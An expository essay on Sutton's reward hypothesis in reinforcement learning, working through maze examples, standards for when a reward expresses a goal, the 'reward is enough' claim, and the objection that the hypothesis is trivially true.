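# The reward hypothesis: what it claims and how it can be read as trivial, false or substantive

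## What the reward hypothesis says and the terms it uses

The reward hypothesis is a claim about goals. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do by trying actions and receiving numerical feedback. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed it in 2004. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), states it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*.

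Sutton's claim covers "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Sutton holds that any of these "can be well thought of as maximization" of one quantity, the expected value of a "cumulative sum". The sum adds up a "received scalar signal", called reward. A scalar is a single number. In other words, for anything that a person, an animal or a machine might be trying to do, there is some way of assigning a number to each moment such that trying to do that thing amounts to trying to make the total as large as possible on average.

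*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) pairs Sutton's sentence with the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. If the hypothesis is right and intelligence is defined this way, building artificial intelligence requires only solving reinforcement learning. But Sutton's sentence is informal, and most of the argument about it is over what its words mean. It relies on a few technical terms, which can all be introduced with the example of a robot in a maze.

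### The loop of agent and environment

The maze has two ways out, one of 5 steps and one of 8. The designer, who chooses the reward, wants the robot out quickly.

Reinforcement learning splits this situation in two. The agent chooses actions; the environment is everything the agent acts on. At each step the agent receives a description of the present situation, the state, and picks an action. One step later the environment returns a number, the reward, along with a new state. Writing S for states, A for actions and R for rewards, a run goes like this:

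S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, …

In the maze, the state is the square the robot stands on, and an action is a move to a neighbouring square. States and actions can be more complex. In Sutton and Barto's example of a controller for a vat of bacteria, the state is a list of sensor readings, and an action sets both the temperature and the stirring rate. The reward is still one number, the rate at which the vat produces a useful chemical.

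Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors are part of the environment, and so is the machinery that computes the reward, even if it is physically inside the robot. The agent may know exactly how its reward is computed, but it cannot change that computation.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting:

π(a | s) = the probability of taking action a in state s.

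"Always take the short route" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at the fork".

The return is what a run earns in total:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

This is the sum of the rewards from the first step to the last, step n. Because the policy or the environment may involve chance, one policy can produce many different runs, and the hypothesis speaks of the average over them, the expected value:

E[G] = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + …

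Here run i occurs with probability pᵢ and has return gᵢ. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Some tasks have no last step, and a sum of endlessly many rewards can be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ. If γ is below 1 and rewards stay within bounds, the total is finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Discounting also makes the agent prefer earlier rewards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ at 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. Murphy adds that one can interpret 1 − γ as the probability that everything ends at the next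 step.

### One goal, several rewards

To get the robot to leave quickly, designers commonly give it a reward of −1 for every step. The short route then has a return of −5 and the long route −8, so the short route has the higher return.

Another natural choice is a reward of +1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. Without discounting, the short route, the long route and a run that wanders for 800 steps before reaching the exit all return 1. Sutton and Barto set an exercise in which a robot with this reward shows no improvement at escaping, and the student has to explain why. The robot doesn't improve because its return is the same however long it takes to escape, not because of a fault in the learning. A discount factor of 0.9 makes the return depend on speed. The +1 now arrives after four delays on the short route and seven on the long one, so the two routes return 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and 0.9⁷ =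 0.478.

Herrmann, Abel and Albrecht (2025) put almost this puzzle to their students in *Reinforcement Learning*, an introductory lecture at the University of Edinburgh, asking what difference it makes to give a reward of −1 instead of 0 away from the target. In the maze, the answer depends on the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9 under both schemes, a run's return under the step penalty is exactly 9 times its return under the exit reward, minus 10 (−4.10 for the short route and −5.70 for the long one). Multiplying by a positive number and subtracting a constant preserves every ranking, including rankings of averages, so the two rewards are interchangeable. Without discounting, the two rewards no longer rank runs the same way.

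The undiscounted step penalty and the discounted exit reward both rank 5 steps above 8, but they can rank routes differently once chance enters. "Get out quickly" does not settle which ranking the designer meant. Suppose the short route has a door that jams on one run in five and adds 20 steps. Under the step penalty, the short route's expected return is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−25) = −9, so the long route is better at −8. Under the discounted exit reward, the short route's expected return is 0.8 × 0.656 + 0.2 × 0.080 = 0.541, so it is still better than the long route at 0.478. The rankings differ because every lost step lowers the return by the same amount under the step penalty, while discounting makes a very late exit only a little worse than a late one.

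Each scheme also has a flaw. *Markov Decision Processes*, a set of course notes by Bochman (2022), records a guest lecture in which the computer scientist Michael Littman compared them. The exit reward on its own gives the robot no reason to hurry. The step penalty causes trouble if there is a small chance of getting stuck for good. Without discounting, a robot that never escapes builds up an unlimited penalty, so a route with a 1 per cent chance of a trap and a route with a 50 per cent chance both have an expected return of minus infinity.

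Even the sign of the rewards can matter. Another of Sutton and Barto's exercises is about adding the same constant to every reward. In a task that never ends, this raises the value of every state by the same amount, so it doesn't change which plan is best. In a maze, where the task ends when the robot leaves, it can. If each step's reward rises by 2, from −1 to +1, the long route earns 8 and the short one 5, and the robot does best by never leaving.

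Quite different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. In the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the designer can give a reward of +1 for every step on which the pole stays up, or can discount future rewards and give −1 at each fall and 0 otherwise. Either way, as Sutton and Barto point out, the agent maximises its return by keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

### Rewards that depend on the past

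All the rewards so far are Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest state and action, and perhaps the state that follows. The name comes from the Markov property, which a state has when it includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Sutton and Barto treat this property as a requirement on how the state is described rather than on the world. If the state leaves out something about the past that matters, that information should be added to the state.

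A history-dependent reward may draw on the entire sequence of observations and actions so far. Suppose that the designer wants the robot to ring a bell somewhere in the maze before it leaves. If the state is only the robot's square, the state at the exit is the same whether or not the bell has rung, so no Markov reward can give +1 there if the robot rang the bell and 0 if it didn't. A history-dependent reward can do this, and so can a Markov reward if the designer adds to the state whether the bell has rung. Whether a goal needs a history-dependent reward therefore depends partly on how the designer defines the state. Murphy notes that in principle one can always restore the Markov property by expanding the state to include the whole past.

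In practice that takes a lot of computation. A robot with four possible moves has 65,536 different sequences of eight moves, and the number quadruples with each further step. Partly because of this growth, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider only Markov rewards in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*; they doubt that an agent could reasonably learn from rewards over arbitrary histories. As a compromise, a reward can depend on a short stretch of recent history. Murphy describes a system for the video game Minecraft whose goals are written as ordinary sentences, such as an instruction to shear a sheep for wool. A single frame of the game may not show whether the goal has been met, so the system computes its reward from the last several frames.

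### Two standards for expressing a goal

There is a weaker and a stronger standard for when a reward expresses a goal, and people who disagree about the hypothesis are sometimes just using different standards.

The weaker standard requires only that the reward make the desired policy optimal, meaning that this policy has the highest expected return. The stronger standard requires expected return to rank all the alternatives in the same order as the goal does, including the undesirable ones.

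Suppose the maze has a pit six steps from the start, and falling into it ends the run. The designer likes the short route best, accepts the long route, and considers falling into the pit by far the worst outcome.

| Policy | Designer's ranking | −1 per step, no discounting | +1 at the exit, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, 5 steps | Best | −5 | 0.656 |
| Long route, 8 steps | Second | −8 | 0.478 |
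| Into the pit on step 6 | Worst | −6 | 0 |

Both rewards rank the short route first, which meets the weaker standard, but only the exit reward meets the stronger one. The step penalty ranks the pit above the long route, because falling in ends the run two steps sooner. Nobody will notice this as long as the short route is open and the robot has learned to take it. If the short route is blocked, the robot heads for the pit. A designer who foresees this problem can easily fix it here with a penalty of 10 for the step into the pit, which brings that policy down to −15.

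Abel and colleagues make the same point with a small grid that contains a goal square and a fire. If the task is to reach the goal as fast as possible, it does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that stands at the start forever, because neither is optimal. They argue that an adequate account of a task should allow such distinctions, and they consider orderings over policies and over trajectories, the particular runs that a policy may produce. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a later lecture in the Edinburgh course, Abel and Herrmann (2025) give an example of an ordering over trajectories that would suit the maze, which is to reach the goal in 5 steps, failing that within 10, and otherwise not to bother.

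The weaker standard must specify how to treat ties. Abel and Herrmann remind their students that every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero. So if the desired policy only has to be among the best, a reward of zero expresses every goal. Abel and colleagues avoid this by requiring the acceptable policies to do strictly better than all the others.

Formal work usually uses the stronger standard. Bowling and colleagues adopt it, requiring that one policy be at least as good as another under the reward exactly when it is at least as good under the goal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the standard to whole methods of stating objectives, such as Markov reward with a fixed discount factor. One method counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ordering of policies that the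 other can.

### Where the wording leaves room

In Sutton's sentence, "expected value" and "cumulative sum" have precise definitions, apart from the choice of discount factor, but four other phrases do not.

"All of what we mean by" could cover every goal that anyone might have, or only the goals that make sense on reflection. On the first reading, one counterexample would refute the hypothesis. "Goals and purposes" could mean an outcome to reach, a way of behaving, or a ranking of everything that might happen, and Murphy thinks the truth of the hypothesis depends on which is meant. "Well thought of" might require only that a suitable reward exists, or also that an agent could compute it and learn from it. Bowling and colleagues point out that a "received" reward might be one the agent works out from its own observations, or one an outside observer supplies as an extra signal.

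The hypothesis can be read in four ways, depending on how these gaps are filled. On the first reading it is trivially true, because with enough freedom in choosing the reward, one can fit a reward to any goal. On the second it is false, because no Markov reward on the squares of a grid can express certain goals, such as always moving in the same direction. On the third it is true under certain conditions. Bowling and colleagues take this view and set out to state exactly which requirements a goal must meet. On the fourth it is a working assumption, to be judged by the research it supports. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among three dogmas that have shaped the field.

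## How Sutton, Littman and others have worded the claim

Sutton's sentence is only a claim about representation, that one can write any goal as the maximisation of some reward. People who restate it often make a different claim, either that intelligent behaviour comes from seeking reward (a claim about explanation) or that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence (a claim about sufficiency).

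A thermostat shows how these wordings differ. One can represent its goal as a reward, such as the negative of the difference in degrees between the room's temperature and the setting. But the thermostat does not seek that reward. It follows a built-in rule for switching the heating on and off, and would do so even if nobody had thought of the reward. Keeping the room at exactly the right temperature does not make it intelligent either. In an interview for AIhub, *What is AI?* (2021), the psychologist Stephen Hanson raised the similar case of a furnace with Sutton. Sutton answered that holding a temperature steady is in one way the opposite of maximising reward, because a heating controller is told what to do and a reward maximiser has to figure it out.

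### Sutton's sentence and its paraphrases

Sutton put the sentence on a web page in 2004, according to *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Taha's report on a conference session with Sutton. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto allow that the surrounding framework of states, actions and rewards may not usefully represent every problem of learning to make decisions, and they ask students to look for clear exceptions.

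Most later versions are shorter. Sutton told Hanson that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising a single number that we receive from the world, and added that it had taken many years to become comfortable with the idea. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-authored, speculates in a footnote that rewards may represent all goals. In the slides for McGill University's *On Tasks and Rewards*, a lecturer on a 2022 course restated the hypothesis as a claim one could try to prove: for any task and environment, some reward function "realizes" the task in that environment. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, keeps "well thought of" but drops "what we mean by".

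| Version | Which goals | How they relate to reward | What the agent maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton, 2004 | "what we mean by goals and purposes", all of it | "can be well thought of as" | the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received number |
| Sutton in conversation, 2021 (AIhub) | all goals and purposes | can be thought of as | a single number received from the world |
| Silver and colleagues, 2021 | all goals | may be represented by | rewards |
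| McGill University, 2022 | any task, in any environment | a reward function "realizes" the task | expected return from the starting state |
| Abel and colleagues, 2024 | all goals and purposes | can be well thought of as | a reward signal |

The words "what we mean by" make Sutton's sentence partly a claim about a concept, which gives its defender a reply to awkward cases. For example, no Markov reward on the squares of a grid can express the instruction always to move in the same direction. A defender of Sutton's sentence can answer that this is a rule of conduct and not a purpose, since hardly anyone would adopt it except for the sake of something else. That answer is harder to give in defense of the shorter wording, "all goals", which doesn't appeal to what people ordinarily mean. But Sutton's phrase also invites an objection. If part of what we mean by a purpose is that a person has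 reasons for it, or would hold to it under temptation, then a reward that merely reproduces the person's choices has not captured *all* of what we mean.

"Well thought of" makes the claim about usefulness, which comes in degrees. Opticians, for example, are right to think of light as travelling in straight lines when they make spectacles, although light also bends around edges. If "represented by" or "realizes" replaces the phrase, the claim is either true or false, and a single counterexample refutes it. But the replacement is easier to satisfy in another respect, because a reward that nobody could calculate may still represent a goal mathematically, though few people would call it a good way of thinking about the goal.

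The McGill version also lets the reward change with the environment. Suppose the short route through the maze is on the left. A reward of +1 for turning left at the fork sends the robot down the short route. In a mirror image of the maze, the same reward sends it down the long one, so the designer would need to reward turning right instead. Using a different reward for each maze satisfies the McGill wording, even though neither reward has much to do with getting out quickly. The step penalty works in both mazes. Bowling and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that one reward must work in every environment, because they define a goal as a ranking of histories and of probability distributions over histories, without mentioning any environment.

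The shortest versions also leave out the sum. In Sutton's chess example, every reward is zero until the game ends, so an agent that maximized only the next reward, rather than the total still to come, would have no reason to prefer one opening move to another. Leaving out "expected value" hides how the claim treats chance, including the assumption that a gamble is worth exactly the average of its returns.

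### Littman's two versions

Michael Littman did more than anyone else to spread the reward hypothesis, but in a 2015 tutorial Littman presented a different one. According to *Basics of Computational Reinforcement Learning*, Synced's review of the tutorial, the "reinforcement-learning hypothesis" was that intelligent behaviour "arises from" what an individual does when "seeking to maximize" its reward in a complex and changing world.

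This claim is about behaviour rather than goals, and the phrase "arises from" makes it a causal explanation. It requires the individual to be *seeking* reward. It also requires the world to be complex and changing, a condition that Sutton's sentence lacks and that presumably explains why a thermostat would not count.

Evidence bears on the two claims differently. Hanson told Sutton about experiments from the 1970s in which animals had learned to press a lever for food. The experimenters then put a bowl of free food at the back of the cage, but the animals left it alone and kept pressing. If the experimenters locked the lever, the animals ate a little from the bowl and then went back to check whether the lever was working again. This is weak evidence against the claim about representation, because one can write down a reward that includes something for working the lever. Littman's claim also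 requires that the animals actually receive such a reward and press because of it. Sutton replied that we don't know what our rewards are, and that they probably include more than food and drink.

After stating the hypothesis, Littman asked where reward signals come from and how an algorithm can search the possible behaviours for one that maximises them. The first question also appears in the tutorial as the designer's problem of how to deliver reward so that the agent adopts desirable behaviour.

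By 2017, Littman was using Sutton's sentence in a guest lecture for an online course, and lecturers now often credit it to both of them. Bochman's notes on the lecture record that Littman introduced it by adapting the saying about giving a man a fish. If you give a man a fish, he eats for a day, which is like traditional programming. If you teach him to fish, he eats for a lifetime, which is like supervised learning, where a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. If you give him a *need* for fish, he'll figure it out, which is reinforcement learning.

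The joke implies much more than the sentence it introduces. Sutton's sentence would let us describe the man's purpose as a total of fish-related reward, but it doesn't imply that he will ever catch a fish. We believe he'll figure it out because he already has hands, eyes, a memory and probably neighbours who fish. Whether a learner that starts with much less would manage it is a question about whether reward is sufficient and how good the learner is.

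In the saying, somebody also *gives* the man his need. In the lecture, Littman listed several ways an agent might get its reward. A person can program it or provide it as feedback while the agent acts. An algorithm can infer it from examples of good behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning), or an optimisation process such as evolution can produce it. Littman's example of a reward that is hard to write down was a car's air conditioning. Running it uses fuel, which is easy to measure, but the benefit is the comfort of passengers who may each want something different. Littman then discussed challenges to the hypothesis, including risk aversion and diversity of behaviour.

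### From a claim about goals to a claim about AI

Bowling and colleagues point out that Sutton's sentence has large consequences for AI if one also accepts McCarthy's 1998 definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A system that could maximise any reward in any environment would then have all possible intelligence, so solving reinforcement learning would be enough to solve AI.

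The inference depends heavily on the definition. Silver and colleagues also use it, as did Sutton in an interview with Hanson, adding that the ability comes in degrees and that cats have a good deal of it. On this definition, intelligence does not include the choice of goals, so someone who pursues a foolish aim with great skill is intelligent. Sutton ended the interview with a rather different picture, suggesting that people are beings who try to understand their world by learning to predict and control what they observe, and that this activity never ends and is separate from getting something. One can reconcile the two views by counting understanding as a goal with its own reward, and Sutton seemed inclined to do so. But the reward then has to include the value of understanding, which makes it much harder to specify than a reward of food or points in a game.

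"Computational part" also matters because it restricts what a goal can be. Suppose the robot's goal is just the policy "go left at the fork, straight on, then right at the end". Achieving it takes no intelligence, since the only computation left is to carry out the instructions or rewrite them in another form. Bowling and colleagues make this objection to defining goals by behaviour. They therefore state goals as preferences over what happens, which leaves the agent to work out how to bring about what is preferred.

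Bowling and colleagues call goals subjective if the agent can work out the reward for itself, and objective if they belong to a designer, who may observe things that the agent can't and who sends it the reward as a number at each step. An agent with objective goals needs the designer, or some substitute, for as long as it is still learning. Silver and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, "as judged by occasional human inspection". However well the robot maximises reward, it depends on the inspector to judge what counts as clean.

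Some goals have a reward in principle that nobody can supply. A history-dependent reward may require too much memory for the agent and, Bowling and colleagues add, for an outside observer too. Even when a usable reward exists, somebody has to find it. Solving reinforcement learning in the ordinary sense answers Littman's question about maximising reward but not the one about where reward comes from. The McGill slides include an algorithm that takes a task and an environment and either produces a suitable Markov reward or reports that none exists. However, it applies only to finite environments, and the designer has to know how the environment works.

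A reward can also express a goal perfectly but be nearly useless to learn from. Suppose the exit of the maze has a lock with a ten-digit code, and the robot gets +1 for opening it and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to type the right code, which is what the designer wants, but the robot gets no sign of whether it is close. Trying one code per second without repeats, it would need about 160 years on average. The formal version in the McGill lecture explicitly leaves out the dynamics of learning. Silver and colleagues do consider learning, and they regard rewards along the way as an essential part of the problem when experience is long or endless, because otherwise there would be nothing to learn from.

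None of this makes the inference invalid, but the significance of its conclusion depends on what "solving reinforcement learning" means. If it means having a system that maximises any reward in any environment as well as possible, the conclusion is close to a tautology. Sutton more or less accepted this in the interview, saying that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". If it means having good learning algorithms of the kind the field now studies, the conclusion is much more interesting, but Sutton's sentence and McCarthy's definition don't support it.

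In a footnote, Bowling and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning might be necessary for AI as well as sufficient, because a system that could achieve everything we mean by goals would have to maximise expected reward, at least implicitly. A system that had learned all its skills by imitating people, without ever receiving a reward, would still count as solving the reinforcement learning problem if it achieved the goals. The suggested requirement therefore applies to a system's performance, however the system was trained.

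### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made the claim about sufficiency in 2021. They proposed that intelligence, and all the abilities that go with it, can be understood as means by which an agent maximises reward in its environment. Their hypothesis is about the abilities an agent would develop in pursuing a single reward, and they warn against confusing it with the reward hypothesis, which is about whether a reward exists for each goal.

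One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward is the relief of hunger. To keep hunger low in a real wood, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. No one has to set perception, planning or social intelligence as separate goals, because the squirrel needs them all to keep its hunger low. Silver and colleagues think that this also explains why an ability exists. If researchers study classifying crocodiles as a goal of its own, they may learn how an animal tells crocodiles from logs, but not that it does so to avoid being eaten.

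The reward need not have anything to do with intelligence. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do really well, it would need to find beaches, understand the tides and persuade people to help. Eventually it might invent new technology or found a pebble-collecting corporation. Silver and colleagues conclude that intelligence may emerge largely regardless of which reward is chosen. But the pebble collector, though highly intelligent, would be useful only to people who wanted pebbles. A designer who wants something in particular still faces the problem of representation, where the choice of reward is crucial.

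Silver and colleagues call their hypothesis "much stronger" than the observation that some reward can induce any given behaviour. For example, one could always get an agent to produce grammatical sentences by rewarding it for them, but they predict that language would appear in the service of some other reward. This prediction is bolder, but it doesn't imply the reward hypothesis, because a simple reward such as one for collecting pebbles might be enough to produce intelligence even if no reward could express certain goals. Nor does the reward hypothesis imply their prediction, since agents that pursued simple rewards might remain simple even if every goal could be expressed as a reward.

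The argument for the hypothesis depends on the word "maximise". In a rich enough environment, earning the most reward possible may well require every ability on the list, but earning plenty of reward may require very few. Silver and colleagues count reproductive success as one possible reward, and by that measure bacteria do extremely well without language or tools, in the same natural world as people. A defender can reply that bacteria are doing as well as such small organisms can, and that a more capable agent would go further. Silver and colleagues allow for limits on an agent's memory and machinery, and by a good agent they mean one that is good at maximising reward, perhaps with undiscovered algorithms. But the more capable the agent has to be at the outset, the less of its intelligence we can attribute to the reward.

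Silver and colleagues' best evidence comes from games. Early research on Go treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero had a single reward, which was 0 until the last move and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned all of these skills together and found new openings. The same method then learned chess. This supports the idea that many abilities can come from one simple reward, though they acknowledge that such environments are far narrower than the natural world.

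Other routes to the same abilities don't count against the hypothesis, since "enough" doesn't mean "necessary". In the slides for a 2025 McGill University lecture, *Reward is Enough*, the lecturer credits major recent advances in language to predicting the next word in a large body of text. Those advances came without an agent seeking reward in an environment, but reward might also have worked. The lecturer treats the 2021 paper as a thought experiment and proposes "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better title. That title drops the commitment to a single number, which Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) had disputed in *Scalar reward is not enough*.

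### Enough for the problem

Hanson doubted that reward could be enough, because an intelligent agent also needs a model of how the world will respond to its actions, and asked whether the paper should have explained how to make one. Sutton said that it couldn't, because the paper was about the problem and not about methods of solution: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." He agreed that an agent needs a model. The idea is that the agent needs one to get reward, so reward gives it a reason to build the model but contains no instructions for building it.

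Sutton explained the distinction using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing a system that computes. The top level covers what the system computes and why, the second covers the algorithm, and the third covers the physical machinery. Sutton placed reward at the top level. Disputes over whether to use neural networks or symbolic rules are about the algorithm, and the hypothesis is compatible with either approach.

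The name "reinforcement learning" obscures this, because people use it for the problem, the methods and the whole field. Silver and colleagues compare it to mountain climbing, which can mean the task of getting up a peak, the ropes and pitons, or the pastime. The claim that solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for AI is about the problem, though it can easily be mistaken for a recommendation of a particular method.

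In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver and colleagues take no position in their main hypothesis on how the agent works, but they separately propose a method, trial-and-error learning. They conjecture that powerful agents which learn this way to maximise reward will, in complex environments, come to show general intelligence in practice. They offer no guarantee of how much experience this would take, and they accept that learning can fail in some constructed environments. If trial and error turned out to be hopelessly slow in the natural world, the conjecture would be false, but what Sutton told Hanson about the problem could still be true.

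## The view that the hypothesis is trivially true

If a designer may choose any reward, every goal has some reward that fits it. On this view, Sutton's sentence is true only because nothing could make it false. The case rests on three simple rewards that prove rather different things: one given for following a desired policy, one that is always zero, and one that tracks changes in utility.

### Paying for the desired actions

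One thing that "goals and purposes" could mean is a fixed way of behaving. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the hypothesis is then true, and their proof is a single formula. Write π* for the desired policy and π*(s) for the action it prescribes in state s. The designer pays +1 for that action and −1 for any other:

r(s, a) = +1 if a = π*(s), otherwise −1

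Suppose the task never ends and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that follows π* receives 1 at every step, so its return is 10. No policy can beat that, because no step gives a reward above 1. An agent that gets the first action wrong and follows π* from then on has a return of −1 + 9 = 8.

The formula needs a correction in tasks that end, because the agent may be able to collect more reward by making the run longer. Suppose π* takes the short route out of the maze, and a wrong move on the last square drops the robot through a trapdoor back to the start. Leaving directly earns 5. Each trip through the trapdoor earns 3 (four correct moves and one wrong one), and the robot can still earn the 5 afterwards, so it does best to keep going round. A reward of 0 for the desired action and −1 for any other solves the problem, because π* then has a return of 0 and any policy that might make a wrong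 move along the way has a negative expected return.

The policy has to be deterministic, with a single action for each state. No Markov reward can make tossing a coin at the fork better than both going left and going right, since the coin toss's expected return is the average of the other two. The policy also has to be memoryless, so that its choice depends only on the current state. A robot that should ring a bell and then come back the same way has to act differently on the same square, so its policy is not memoryless unless the state includes whether the bell has been rung.

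AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, describes a history-dependent version of the same idea. Its example is a creature that just twitches around on the ground. If a situation is defined as the entire history of the world so far, the creature can be given a utility of 1 for doing whatever it in fact does in each situation and 0 for doing anything else. Every twitch then maximizes its utility.

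The policy-copying reward meets only the weaker standard for expressing a goal, which is to make the desired policy optimal. It doesn't depend on where wrong moves lead, so a wrong move into a pit gets the same reward as a wrong move onto the long route. For this reason, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prefer to define goals as preferences, which specify how good any behaviour is, not just whether it is the right one.

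One small qualification is that any policy that differs from π* only on squares neither of them reaches has the same return as π*. Bowling and colleagues treat such policies as equally good because they produce the same histories with the same probabilities.

### A reward of zero

A reward of zero at every step is even simpler, and it makes every policy optimal. Any other constant reward has the same effect if all runs are equally long or never end. In the maze, the short route ends the run sooner, so the constant step penalty of −1 favours it.

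In their Edinburgh lecture, Abel and Herrmann present this as a fundamental limitation of inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward from behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere is always a correct answer, because every behaviour maximises it. So the statement "this behaviour maximises some reward" rules out no behaviour. It is as true of a robot that spins on the spot as of one that leaves by the short route.

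One could require the desired policy to do strictly better than any policy that behaves differently. This excludes the zero reward but still leaves the hypothesis with little content, because the policy-copying reward, suitably corrected, meets the stricter requirement for every deterministic, memoryless policy. Abel and Herrmann mention another remedy, choosing among the rewards that fit by a further criterion such as simplicity. Simplicity alone is not enough, because no reward is simpler than the zero reward.

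### Paying for changes in utility

The third reward starts from preferences over histories, which is how Bowling and colleagues define a goal. If the preferences meet certain conditions of rationality, there is a utility function u that gives each history a number, and its expected value reproduces the preferences. It remains to turn one number for a whole history into a reward at each step. The solution is to pay the agent the change in utility:

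r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h is the history so far, t is the latest observation and action, and h·t is the history with t added to the end. Suppose the utility is 0 at the start and then 2, 1 and 5 after the first three steps.

| Step | Utility of the history so far | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | |
| 1 | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The rewards add up to 2 − 1 + 4 = 5, which is the utility of the complete history. Each utility in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, and the return always equals the final utility minus the starting utility. Since every run starts from the same utility, the return ranks complete runs exactly as the utility function does. The same is true of averages over runs, and therefore of policies.

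The cancellation works only if the rewards are undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return in the example is 2 − 0.9 + 3.24 = 4.34. A run whose utility rises to 4.5 on the first step and stays there would have a higher return, 4.5, although its final utility is lower.

The change-in-utility reward meets the stronger standard because it reproduces the whole ordering, and Bowling and colleagues say that the hypothesis then "trivially" holds under their interpretation. But somebody first has to supply a utility for every possible history. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that without further assumptions, each history is an independent case. Even if we knew the utilities of a thousand histories, we might be unable to infer the utility of another.

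The reward also depends on the whole history, so an agent can't always compute it from its latest observation, as Bowling and colleagues point out.

The reward also cannot contain more information than the utility function it came from. For example, the twitching creature's utility is 1 as long as it behaves as it actually does, and 0 after any departure from that behaviour. The reward, which is the change in utility, is therefore 0 for each expected twitch and −1 for the first departure. This is the same as the corrected policy-copying reward, except that it depends on the history and penalises only the first departure.

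| Reward | What someone must already have | What it achieves | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-copying | A deterministic, memoryless policy | Makes that policy optimal | The latest state and action |
| Zero | Nothing | Makes every policy optimal | Nothing |
| Change-in-utility | A utility for every history | Reproduces the ordering of all policies | The whole history |

### The charge of emptiness

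The critic objects that a designer can write down a useful reward of this kind only after working out what it should express, even if the reward then does what its inventors promise. To give +1 for each desired action in chess, the designer has to know the best move in every position, whereas giving +1 for a win requires knowing only the rules. Working out the best moves from the rules is the hard part of playing chess, and with the policy-copying reward the designer has to do it before the agent starts.

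Such a reward is circular when used as an explanation. Herbert Roitblat made this objection to Silver and colleagues in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). In a play by Molière, a student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue, which only names what needed explaining. Roitblat thinks reward maximisation is the same sort of answer, because it treats achieving goals as both what intelligence is and what explains it.

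Roitblat recalls that the linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar complaint about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who assumed that there must have been some reward for anything a person did. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", we can suppose that saying it was rewarding. We could have supposed the same if the person had said "nice frame" instead, and we could not have predicted either remark.

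Hanson raised a related difficulty in the AIhub interview with Sutton. A child says "we go to the store", the mother corrects it to "we went", and the child insists on "we go". A theorist can say that insisting was itself rewarding for the child, but we learn nothing from this if the only evidence for the reward is that the child insisted.

In the same interview, Sutton came close to accepting the charge when he said that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". His remark combines McCarthy's definition of intelligence with the reward hypothesis, the premise that any goal can be formulated as reward. If the only support for the hypothesis is that someone who already knows the goal can always construct a matching reward, we learn nothing from the conclusion about which machines would be intelligent.

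A defender might reply that even if the hypothesis is trivial, it can still be useful, just as latitude and longitude let us write down any position and calculate with it without explaining where a ship is going. This is a fair defence of Sutton's sentence as a claim about representation, but it doesn't support Littman's claim that intelligent behaviour arises from seeking reward.

### The same dispute in ethics

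Moral philosophers have had a very similar argument. Consequentialists hold that an action is right exactly when its outcome is the best available. Their opponents think, for example, that breaking a promise can be wrong even when it would have the best outcome. In 1993 James Dreier described a simple way to restate an opposing theory as a form of consequentialism, by counting whatever features of an action the theory considers relevant among the action's consequences. A broken promise then counts as a bad outcome in itself. Portmore (2007) argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* that this works for any plausible theory.

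The resulting theory reaches the same verdicts for different reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one theory holds that lying is wrong because God wills us not to lie. Its consequentialist counterpart also forbids lying, but its reason is that an outcome in which one lies ranks below an outcome in which one obeys all the commandments. Similarly, a reward that reproduces a conscientious person's choices leaves out the person's reasons for making them.

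Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, compares the rewriting to hiring someone to paint a red house blue and getting a blue replica next door, while the original stays red. Brown answers this worry for the consequentialist by stipulating that "the good" simply names whatever we ought to maximise. This seems to invite the charge that the claim is empty, since "we ought to maximise the good" now sounds like "we ought to maximise what we ought to maximise".

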